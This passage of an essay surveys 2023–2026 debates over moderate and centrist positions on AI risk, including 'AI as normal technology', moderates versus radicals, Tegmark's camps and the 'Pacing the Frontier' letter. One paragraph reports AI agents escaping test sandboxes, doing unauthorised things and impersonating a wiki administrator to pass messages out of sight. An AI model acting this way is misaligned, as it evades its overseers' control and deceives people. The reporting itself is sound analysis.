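They then tell readers who want a moderate position that theirs may be "already the middle ground you are looking for". Because they expect AI to matter as much as electricity, they argue that only people in the Silicon Valley bubble could consider their view sceptical. They decline to look for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, but claim the middle of a wider range of views that includes people who think AI hardly matters. Quartz places normal technology between Andreessen's manifesto and warnings of extinction, and makes a disputed forecast sound like common sense by calling it the "boring middle" and the "middle path".

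The warning against mixing is also too strong. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agreed with them that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its dangers were unpredictable enough to justify extraordinary government action.

*An AI Realist Manifesto*, a 2023 post, is much closer to pure centrist framing. In the subtitle, the writer promises something "more reasonable" than either "Doomer" or "Foomer", the post's term for people eager to build AI. The writer puts Yudkowsky and Elon Musk in the first camp and LeCun and Altman in the second, and claims "a reasonable center". (These "realists" are not the ones in the three-sided account of the debate.) In one argument for the centre, the writer takes the constant movement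 of people and organisations between the camps as a sign that neither camp has a firm grasp of the issue. This argument is weak, since people also change sides when they learn something.

The manifesto lists ten beliefs. Its writer thinks sudden jumps in capability would be very dangerous but are unlikely, and that smaller disasters will teach people to be careful before a fatal one. The writer thinks decision-makers might need, at most, the collapse of an entire nation as a warning. The writer also expects existing safety techniques to carry over to more advanced AI. One of them is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do, and which the writer says helps guide self-driving cars. None of these beliefs is a midpoint between Yudkowsky's views and LeCun's. The writer approves of a voluntary slowdown but opposes any government involvement. A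 legislator with that position would have been at one end of the debates over SB 1047 and the federal bills.

Readers disputed both the forecast and the framing. One said that the world was already getting warnings and learning little from them, and doubted that a very large one would come in time. Another thought that most people working full-time on AI safety were already between the camps, and that the media presented only the most extreme figures. The writer welcomed this but said that reasonable centrism needed more publicity. If that reader was right, many specialists already held the view that the manifesto presented as a third way.

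### Objections to the thesis

Some critics think "normal" is the wrong word. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan described a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. A system that can run a company seems to need much the same general intelligence as a person. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded part of this, writing that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". The objection also affects their argument, because the more capable the systems they foresee, the more their conclusions depend on the claim that such systems are easy to control.

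*AI is not normal technology*, published on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because something can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. It calls the view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", but says the policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is not normal, slowing down one's own defences while adversaries speed up their attacks is especially dangerous. People can therefore agree on resilience while disagreeing about what kind of technology AI is.

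In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything people can do, and do it better. Developers can pay people to be recorded doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings, and theahura has heard no good reason why this wouldn't work for any task. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many of the limits on AI come from laws and institutions, so a more capable system would not remove them. That is a fair answer about jobs, but it is less reassuring about a system that someone uses to break the law.

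Another problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe the median outcome and gave no probabilities. Most people who worry about catastrophe aren't claiming it is the median outcome. Most houses never burn down, but people still buy fire insurance. In November 2026 the forecaster Ege Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he also gave about a 20% chance to an "intelligence explosion" that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference and that a serious plan was needed either way.

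Eli Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, debated Kapoor and conceded in turn that Kapoor's slow forecast was plausible, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. If each side finds the other's scenario possible, they need to argue about how likely each one is, which is hard to do with a worldview that doesn't include probabilities.

### The thesis in late 2026

When Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson in 2026, the evidence on jobs fit the "normal technology" thesis. Thompson had noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate.

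AI's abilities had meanwhile become extraordinary. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. This doesn't refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology, because Narayanan and Kapoor had never said that progress in capabilities would stop. They had also warned readers not to become more sceptical of the framework because of a new breakthrough, or to be won over to it by a disappointing model.

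Even some people who expect superintelligence soon agree that AI is not yet replacing most office workers. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but says it is "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks the reason is that current models lack basic learning abilities that people rely on in their jobs. If he is right, part of the delay comes from AI itself and could shrink quickly once developers solve that problem, but the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would remain.

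The evidence about AI research is harder for them to accommodate. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn does the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, reported that Anthropic warned investors in early November 2026 that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress. Zinner dates the company's disclosure that it had met the threshold to 10 November. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), METR's finding that AI was roughly doubling Anthropic's pace was the main reason the *AI 2027* writers moved their most likely date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. "Nowhere close" was a poor forecast, even though most of this evidence comes from the companies and doubling the pace of research is not the same as a loop that runs without people.

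The argument from slow adoption is also weaker when applied to AI research. The companies that invent new models use them first, and can build the next ones with them without waiting for customers or regulators to adapt. AI companies and attackers are the least affected by the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and arguments about catastrophe are mostly about what these two groups might do. Both could therefore pose a great deal of danger even if the economy changes slowly.

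Narayanan's emphasis has shifted. The 2025 guide said that the thesis held even if AI began to improve itself, since the limits on its power were largely external, and admitted only in a footnote that self-improvement would make him and his co-author more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but said he wasn't very worried about it, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He was still arguing for the framework in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

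Narayanan and Kapoor also sound less confident about safety than before. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared people were for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." In their 2026 essay, he and Kapoor wrote that they did not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and that cyberattacks put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also conceded that the American government had invested little in resilience and was not very good at the ordinary policymaking it requires. This weakens their case in practice, since relying on many competent agencies may be no more achievable than relying on a strict licence.

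Control has also proved harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, describes three major incidents by September 2026 in which AI agents escaped isolated test environments and did unauthorised things. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German wiki to exchange messages, and impersonated its administrator by registering a nearly identical name with one Cyrillic letter. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better engineering would have prevented this, and that nobody lost control permanently. But OpenAI apparently knew of the incident for months before the public did, and people can't become resilient to failures they don't hear about.

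### Accountability now

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, proposes focusing instead on the systems that companies are already building and on who is accountable for the harm. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that "extreme positions, both optimistic and pessimistic" drive too many debates. They say they still take long-term risks seriously.

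They mainly criticize longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. They argue that, under this view, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by trillions of future lives, outweighs every present concern, including human rights. They also object that the 1% is only an opinion, and that the calculation looks neutral but omits values that are hard to count, such as dignity.

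This is a reasonable objection to that calculation, but the worry about AI doesn't depend on the calculation. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive would mean about 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. Loi and colleagues also have to judge probabilities themselves. They write that human rights violations could erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats, and they call this route to collapse "comparably plausible" to misaligned AI. They admit that part of the argument needs more empirical research.

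They also accuse both optimists and pessimists of treating superintelligence as inevitable. Their example of a pessimist is Yudkowsky, but the 2023 article they cite calls for the world to shut AI development down, so he must think people can prevent superintelligence. Their claim that worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies has a similar problem. The worry may be convenient if it leads to a grant for safety research, but it is much less so if it leads to a ban on training.

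Their practical proposals don't depend on any of this. They want systematic assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and they have tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation. In recent German and Swiss elections, the safeguards often failed to recognise regional candidates. Developers should fix that whether or not superintelligence is coming, and whether or not other people are extreme.

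Another example is Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026), which Tech Policy Press published in September. Sinha wrote that panic over rogue machines is "matched only by the utopian hype", and that both depend on broken metaphors. But two forecasts can use equally bad metaphors without being equally wrong, so a critic still has to work out how likely each one is. Calling them matching exaggerations makes it easy to skip that work. Moody also dislikes the word "rogue", which he thinks treats software as a person, but he goes on to describe what the agents did and why it worries researchers.

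### Why some critics reject the line altogether

Many critics of AI's present harms would deny that they are halfway between fear and enthusiasm. People are placed on that scale by how powerful they expect AI to become, while these critics mainly ask who controls it and who it harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that DAIR treats technology as something people should govern collectively. DAIR is also willing to leave a system unbuilt, a position with no obvious place between Andreessen's and Yudkowsky's.

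The linguist Emily Bender questions whether AI is one thing to fear or welcome. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that companies benefit from lumping together protein prediction, chess programs, translation and software that supposedly spots criminals from their photographs. Someone could sensibly welcome the first and want to ban the last. This is a good reason to distrust general enthusiasm about "AI", but a weaker reply to warnings about superintelligence. Those warnings mostly concern a narrower group of general-purpose models, and a single model can now translate, write software and work on mathematical proofs.

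The political scientist Henry Farrell prefers to call AI a "social technology", like markets and bureaucracies. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) explains that all three produce simplified pictures of a complex society, which lose detail the way a compressed photograph does. On this view, AI can have enormous effects without being any kind of mind, and people should look at whose knowledge it leaves out and who can use it to coerce others.

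*Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative along with doom and abundance. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, told an audience in November that doom and abundance are both stories in which people have no choice. She thought calling AI normal told a similar story, in which technology always moves towards "progress" and the public gets used to it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that the engineers who automated American industry after the Second World War served the interests of owners and government agencies, and that presenting their work as neutral progress protected it from political scrutiny.

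Watters admits that hers may be "a very ungenerous reading", and in one respect it is, since Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. But they also write that AI "is not going away", and in his World Bank slides Narayanan advised policymakers to improve resilience and "promote diffusion". Someone who wants schools to be free to refuse AI really does disagree with that. A school can refuse an AI tutor without taking a view on superintelligence, but a government deciding whether to let a company automate its own research needs to know how likely the dangerous outcomes are, and it can't learn that from an argument about who holds power.

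## Moderates and radicals among people worried about AI

People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic disagree about which of them are the moderates. Some ask AI companies for cheap safety measures, while others want governments to stop the companies. In 2023 Leahy and Alfour accused the more accommodating people of hiding their views. By 2025 the dispute was also about which kind of work helps people think clearly, and whether any position exists between racing to superintelligence and refusing to race.

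### The case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on using AI models safely even if their goals conflict with people's. In August 2025 he published *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* on LessWrong. He used "moderates" to mean people who, like him, look for relatively cheap ways for AI companies to reduce risk and try to get the companies to spend slightly more on doing so. He used "radicals" to mean people who advocate costly restrictions on AI development, such as MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI.

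Shlegeris had often heard that moderates become too friendly to AI companies because they work with the staff. He agreed, but thought this work also had a huge advantage, because the staff knew the technology and their own employers well enough to notice when he was bluffing and find the weak steps in his arguments. He made specific requests and could see whether anyone acted on them. He didn't need to go viral, keep activist allies happy or sound more certain than he was, and he expected to change his mind. Radicals, he thought, mostly addressed politicians and the public, who knew little about AI and engaged only shallowly. Many radicals seemed to him to have become sloppy and to repeat slogans.

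A moderate might ask a company to have a second AI model check all the code its main model writes. An engineer may reply within a week that this would be too slow, and the moderate can then propose checking only the riskiest code. A campaigner for an international treaty could work for ten years without learning which arguments for it were bad.

Shlegeris was excited about many radical projects and did not conclude that moderates have the better strategy. He attributed his differences with radicals partly to specialisation and partly to disagreement about the risk. He worked outside the AI companies and thought that working inside one posed substantial risks to a person's judgement. He admitted that he had mostly equated being a moderate with working with people at AI companies, though a moderate could equally campaign for very mild laws. He later said that he had written the post in about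 20 minutes and should probably have taken longer.

### Whether moderates have an easier question

One commenter pointed out that nearly all the benefits on Shlegeris's list are even greater for physicists, who also have expert colleagues and quick feedback. Recommending moderate work for these reasons might be like telling people to look for lost keys under a streetlight because they can see better there. A defender of the post replied that moderates and radicals are at least working on the same subject. The critic answered that finding cheap measures for a company is much easier than working out how to change the governance of AI enough to prevent extinction. The defender conceded that this reply was about half wrong, but maintained that both groups need to know how fast AI will advance and why it is dangerous.

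That seems about right. Talking to engineers probably helps a person judge what current models can do and what companies will agree to, but it helps much less in judging whether China would honour a treaty.

An expert audience can also judge a large claim poorly. Another commenter described a pattern in which someone argues that superintelligence could cause extinction, and a listener used to technical details finds one step that isn't quite justified. Fixing the step wouldn't change the conclusion, but the listener decides that the speaker doesn't know the subject and goes back to narrower questions.

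Several people thought that moderates face pressures of their own. The feedback that Shlegeris values comes from people at AI companies, so he may absorb their assumptions along with the facts. It is also harder to believe that people are doing something terrible after spending a lot of time with them. One person pointed out in reply that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who are not generally the ones doing harm, but those researchers may have had to reconcile themselves to what their employers do.

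Moderates may also speak less freely about AI companies because they want to protect their relationship with them. Shlegeris agreed that this was a real problem, though more for the community's understanding than for the moderate's own. He said he could be blunt in private, including in fairly large groups. That helps him think clearly, but outsiders can't learn from his private criticism or correct it.

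Yudkowsky was far harsher in his comment on the post, arguing that people become moderates by believing what sounds reasonable to their friends. His examples were two forecasts from people around Open Philanthropy, a median date of 2050 for human-level AI and Joe Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Readers corrected some of his facts, and he accepted the corrections. They also noted that the timeline forecast, made in 2020, gave about a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2040. If Yudkowsky's own median was then around 2040, as one reader inferred from his writing, the two sides had disagreed only about whether the chance by that year was 25% or 50%. Shlegeris replied that his own argument didn't apply to 2020, because people weren't yet pressing AI companies for specific safety practices.

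The best answer to Yudkowsky came from a commenter who said Yudkowsky was criticising moderate beliefs, whereas the post defended moderate strategies. This commenter held many political opinions outside the Overton window but voted for whichever ordinary party seemed less bad at the time. Shlegeris is a similar case, having described AI companies both as full of intelligent people and as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". Another reader doubted that Shlegeris's beliefs were moderate, since they included making deals with misaligned AI systems, sometimes for pieces of the observable universe.

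When asked whether his approach had worked, Shlegeris pointed to AI control, Redwood's speciality, which means preventing a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. Companies were researching it, and Google DeepMind had included it in its safety plan. A sceptic thought the idea was so obvious that the companies would probably have come up with it anyway, but admitted that companies cut corners and may skip even obvious things unless outsiders do the work. Shlegeris, who was well placed to know but not neutral, thought that Redwood had made a big difference to what the companies were planning.

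### What "radical" implies

Shlegeris had warned at the top of the post that his categories were "probably kind of dumb/misleading", and many readers agreed. One said that calling people radicals marks them as outsiders. Another argued that the word implies these people have overestimated the risk, because few would call it radical to stop AI if everyone agreed that it was about to kill them. This is a good objection. People don't usually call a mayor radical for evacuating a city before a hurricane, even though evacuation is a drastic measure.

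Readers suggested "marginalists", "reformers" and "revolutionaries" instead. "Marginalist" is better than "moderate" because it describes how much change a person asks for without implying anything about how dangerous AI is.

One commenter proposed separating the size of a request from how much its audience knows. Someone who tries to convince Anthropic's leaders that their whole strategy is wrong is asking experts for an enormous change, while someone who campaigns publicly for a minor reporting rule is asking non-experts for a small one. Shlegeris's argument is mainly about the audience, so it would favour the first person, who would probably be a radical under his labels.

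A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning disagreed with Shlegeris's description of radicals. The group had recently campaigned about specific testing commitments that it said Google DeepMind had broken, and it had considered how the company's staff would feel about the campaign. But the volunteer conceded that campaigners struggle to have real two-way conversations with people at the leading companies. Shlegeris had claimed such conversations as the advantage moderates have.

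### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divided the field into two camps, with no category for moderates. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* says that Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely" and Camp B doesn't want to race. People in Camp A say that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism or China for instance, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B expect the race to end in extinction, tyranny or a loss of human control.

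Tegmark's test was whether someone would sign a 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. A 2023 statement had called only for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, and Amodei, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had signed it alongside people who wanted to stop them. Tegmark says he offered the 2025 statement to the head of every American frontier developer and none of them signed, so by his test Amodei, who had claimed the middle ground in 2023, was one of the racers.

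Tegmark also made his own camp sound ordinary. He compared the rules it wants with those for medicines, aircraft and restaurants, and said they would leave room for powerful AI tools that cure diseases and raise productivity. A reader thought his example should have been the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, instead of the American drug regulator. The agency is probably a closer comparison for a ban on one especially dangerous technology, but it is much less reassuring.

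Several people replied that they belonged in neither camp. One was annoyed that Tegmark didn't seem to understand the position of trying hard for global coordination, preparing for a rushed world in case that fails, and not expecting a relatively responsible developer to stop on its own. This view is consistent, and close to what Karnofsky had said in 2023. Whether the world should stop and whether one careful company should stop alone are separate questions, and asking "are you for racing?" conflates them. Another reader had given up on the idea of building superintelligence before somebody evil did, and supported Camp B as far as it had any chance. But this reader expected Camp B to fail, and so worked on ways to keep Camp A from killing everyone.

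An OpenAI employee wouldn't sign because nobody had agreed on what "superintelligence" meant, and because a ban would probably drive the work into secrecy. Tegmark had already answered the first objection, saying he thought experts could settle a law's wording once there was the political will to pass it. Many laws do come about that way, but better wording wouldn't stop anyone from working in secret. The employee told colleagues that they could sign without harming their careers. Tegmark, however, had heard from someone at a leading company who would have signed but feared the professional consequences, and he offered to collect signatures from people on the condition that enough of their colleagues signed too.

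Other readers objected to the word "side" because they feared it would turn a policy disagreement into a conflict between two tribes and make people less willing to change their minds. A supporter of Tegmark's division answered that the two groups were trying to do very different things, with very different results, and that pretending to be allies hid this. Another thought it wrong to treat Camp A's position as just one more nuanced view, and compared it to that of the statisticians who had argued that smoking didn't cause cancer.

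*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a direct reply to Tegmark, tried to sort the work into two plans instead of sorting people into camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence later, when it can be done safely. Plan 2 is to make the outcome as good as possible if the race can't be stopped. Someone who works on Plan 2 can still want Plan 1 to succeed. The post argues that because Plan 2 already receives far more money, even people who have more faith in it may do more good by giving an extra dollar to Plan 1.

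The post also describes people who mainly want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. They often work alongside sincere supporters of Plan 2, and the post warns that asking everyone to choose a side will push these two groups closer together. One commenter wasn't sure that sincere supporters of Plan 2 existed. Another had met some and thought they mostly just didn't share the belief that aligning AI is extremely hard. The author conceded that no sharp line separates sincerity from rationalisation.

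Tegmark's question, "would you support a global ban if others accepted it?", is useful to ask a person or a company because it is hard to answer just by calling for balance. It is less useful for sorting people into camps, because someone can refuse to sign a particular statement for reasons unrelated to wanting an AI race.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

Remmelt Ellen, who has organised a training programme for new AI safety researchers, argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" and had never been in the middle. In Ellen's view, they had sped up AI while giving flawed reasons why this would make it safer.

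Much of Ellen's evidence is about the time Anthropic's founders spent at OpenAI, and comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Microsoft was about to provide a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, he wanted to use all of them to train a single model, though some colleagues suggested going more gradually. His team expected that someone else would soon build such models anyway, and he thought a lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before releasing them. Ellen replies that Google's executives refused to invest on that scale until ChatGPT alarmed them, and that OpenAI quickly sold access to GPT-3, which Amodei had not intended. The founders then left and started Anthropic, a competitor. Ellen grants that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but still considers it reckless.

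Ellen admitted that this analysis was not balanced and left out the good things Anthropic's staff had done. One reader found the label "moderate accelerationist" confusing because it might mean someone who wants AI to advance fairly fast, or someone who wants it to advance very fast but with more safety research. The reader compared it to "moderate communist", which could mean a party leader who runs a capitalist economy or a democratic socialist who is halfway to communism.

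An outsider might well share Ellen's suspicion. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, as saying that if people extremely worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the choice of Anthropic's founders in an argument with MIRI's Rob Bensinger in April 2026. He thought that without Anthropic, companies that did little safety research beyond stopping models from saying bad words would have led the race. He also thought that no head of a leading developer would have urged politicians to wake up to the danger, and that alignment research would have had far less computing power. He conceded that AI might have arrived a couple of years later, but thought the extra time would have been pointless because people take the danger seriously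 only as the technology gets close.

Bensinger objected to judging Anthropic against OpenAI or an ordinary company that warns nobody about its products. Anthropic looks good by that comparison, but he thought a company building something that endangers everyone could begin to justify itself only by raising the loudest possible alarm. Amodei had given his 25% chance of things going really badly when an interviewer asked him for a number, and Anthropic had put no urgent warning on its front page. Bensinger also recalled that people had once told MIRI to support OpenAI because they didn't trust the head of DeepMind. He didn't think they had learned to distinguish a company slightly better than its rivals from one good enough to succeed.

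Alexander and Bensinger could both be right. The world may be safer with Anthropic in the race than it would be in the same race without it, and the company may still be taking risks that nobody should take. Ellen's charge depends on how much later the race would have started if the founders had refused to take part. The evidence about Google suggests that the founders made the race start sooner, but any figure in years is a guess. Anthropic's influence on other developers is easier to see. Many of them copied its responsible scaling policy, though Anthropic has since dropped the duty to stop.

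Bensinger later apologised for making his criticism sound harsher and broader than he had meant. He had been listing the harmful effects of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and had funded much early AI safety work. He thought it about 55% likely that the movement's overall effect on AI risk was positive. Shlegeris, a self-described moderate, said that both men had misunderstood who believed what. He thought Bensinger had caricatured the people around Open Philanthropy, but he also found Amodei's doubts about an AI takeover indefensible, which put him further from Anthropic's chief executive on the danger than the word "moderate" suggests.

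### Which demands sound moderate to everyone else

Most people have never heard of any of these camps. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race drew at most a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, a city with a long tradition of protest. Transformer attributed the low turnout partly to the protest's demand, which was that chief executives pledge to pause if everyone else does. Such a pledge is a careful compromise by the field's standards, but it doesn't draw many people to a protest.

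Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these the "symptoms" of unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power, which he thinks also causes the danger that worries the AI safety field. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but believes the movement has to approach the subject by "side roads". One reason is that polls put extinction near the bottom of the public's concerns about AI.

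Sherman's own career shows how easily a speaker can misjudge what an audience will accept. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the race was to burn down the AI labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April 2026, PauseAI, a supposedly radical group, condemned the attack unequivocally, while many ordinary social media users cheered.

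The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He told Transformer that a movement taking up everyone's concerns may stop addressing extinction, and that causes that attract supporters, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. McCoy answers that Congress will pass something regardless, and that whoever has organised voters behind them will shape it. A reader who wanted a broad movement worried instead that the allies in the article were mostly on the left and would have little influence on a Republican administration.

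A demand can also sound moderate to the public and extreme to people in the field, or the other way round. If enough towns refused data centres because of noise and electricity bills, these ordinary-seeming planning decisions could slow AI more than anything Shlegeris asks of the companies. Requiring approval before a product goes on sale is familiar from medicine, but within the field, supporting it for AI would put a person in Tegmark's Camp B. Shlegeris's requests are technical and require few resources, and most voters would have no opinion on them. Leicht's worry applies most clearly to child safety laws, which sound moderate to nearly everyone and could pass without affecting any company's plans to build superintelligence.

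## "Pacing the frontier", 2026

In 2023 Dario Amodei said that stopping AI development, even for a set period, made no more sense than building at full speed. In September 2026 he wrote that all the frontier developers, including his own company, had to slow down. He claimed the middle ground both times. The word for his new position was "pacing", meaning deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI progress without halting it. By then OpenAI's leaders were using the word too.

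### The January essay on "doomerism"

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. In this 38-page essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly and wisely. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. The country might be hostile, work for terrorists or help a dictator seize power. Even if it only traded peacefully, it might put most people out of work.

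He thought it would be absurd to shrug at this, as he said many American policymakers did. But he also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He complained that some people had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", because their measures could destroy economic value and coerce people who doubted the danger and might turn out to be right.

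Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, welcomed much of Amodei's essay but said he was sick of this part. He linked to a summary, viewed three million times, whose writer tried to present Amodei as the reasonable one between two extremes. He thought Amodei was also trying to occupy a sensible middle ground that everyone could accept, by treating two unequal errors as alike. He believed the backlash against AI safety came mainly from a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, and that their language was worse. Marc Andreessen, for example, had called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". Mowshowitz granted that the 2023 pause letter had been a mistake and that some proposed laws had covered models that were too small.

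The two also disagreed about what pessimists believe. Amodei wrote that the pessimistic case assumes an AI system obsessed with a single narrow goal, whereas real models are psychologically complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that the number of goals doesn't matter, because a system that wants a hundred things has as much use for power as a system that wants one. Amodei did endorse what he called a "more moderate" version of the pessimistic case. He thought that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability could plausibly occur together, and that the combination would be existentially dangerous. So his real disagreement with the people he called doomers was about how likely catastrophe was. That disagreement is substantial, but he could have stated it without comparing anyone to a religious believer.

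Amodei's preference for surgical measures was also less clear than it sounded. Mowshowitz agreed that intervention should be as narrow as possible while still working, but said Anthropic had used this kind of argument against measures that were already narrow, including SB 1047. Quartz called the essay a "positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment.

Amodei's next essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was about how slowly governments react. The Decoder reports that he called public concern about AI justified and rejected the idea that the industry merely had a public relations problem. He still did not ask anyone to slow down.

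### The July letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

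At launch the letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By early August it had 1,324, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. Almost nobody from SpaceX's AI division signed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

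He also relays a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed within a day, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of those who had not signed do work unrelated to research. The letter is better evidence of what senior researchers thought than of opinion across the companies.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They did not specify the tools or say what would justify using them, and they avoided the word "extinction". Fortune (2026) called their language careful and slightly vague, and suggested one reason was that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models under few clear rules. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Mowshowitz similarly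 thought the signatories mentioned existing government monitoring to win over the White House.

He thought "pace" was a very strong choice of word because it avoided "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", so people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether anyone would ever need to slow progress, but that having no plan to do so would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and promised accelerationist followers a fight against a permanent pause. All three had agreed to prepare an option to slow down, but they would probably have disagreed about when to use it.

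Supporters also presented the letter as centrist. Daniel Faggella, a commentator on AI, described two terrible extremes, "international tyranny" and releasing uncontrollable AI in every direction, and said the letter was a move towards "the middle". Mowshowitz agreed that it was a middle path. But this description is not very informative, because hardly anyone campaigns for either extreme and nearly every proposal lies between them, including a 20-year ban and a law that only requires companies to publish their test results.

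Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but understated the danger. It opened with the prospect of AI creating a dramatically better future, though this outcome was "not guaranteed". Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement about it by praising better commutes. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because readers might think of models breaking into other companies' computers, while some signatories meant the replacement of humanity.

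Soares proposed that society "may need the option to stop" before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz preferred this wording but thought the letter would have lost many signatures with it. He was probably right, and this is an honest reason to compromise as long as people don't later read the weaker wording as the experts' full opinion. Karnofsky and others had faced the same problem with RSPs in 2023.

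### Amodei's "middle way"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in mid-September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown. He argued that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. "We have sought a middle way," he wrote of Anthropic, meaning that it had tried to build carefully, succeed commercially and make companies compete on safety. He now thought this was not enough, and that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, though progress would "still seem fast".

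One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI. Uncontrolled, this recursive self-improvement could make the systems advance faster than people could understand them.

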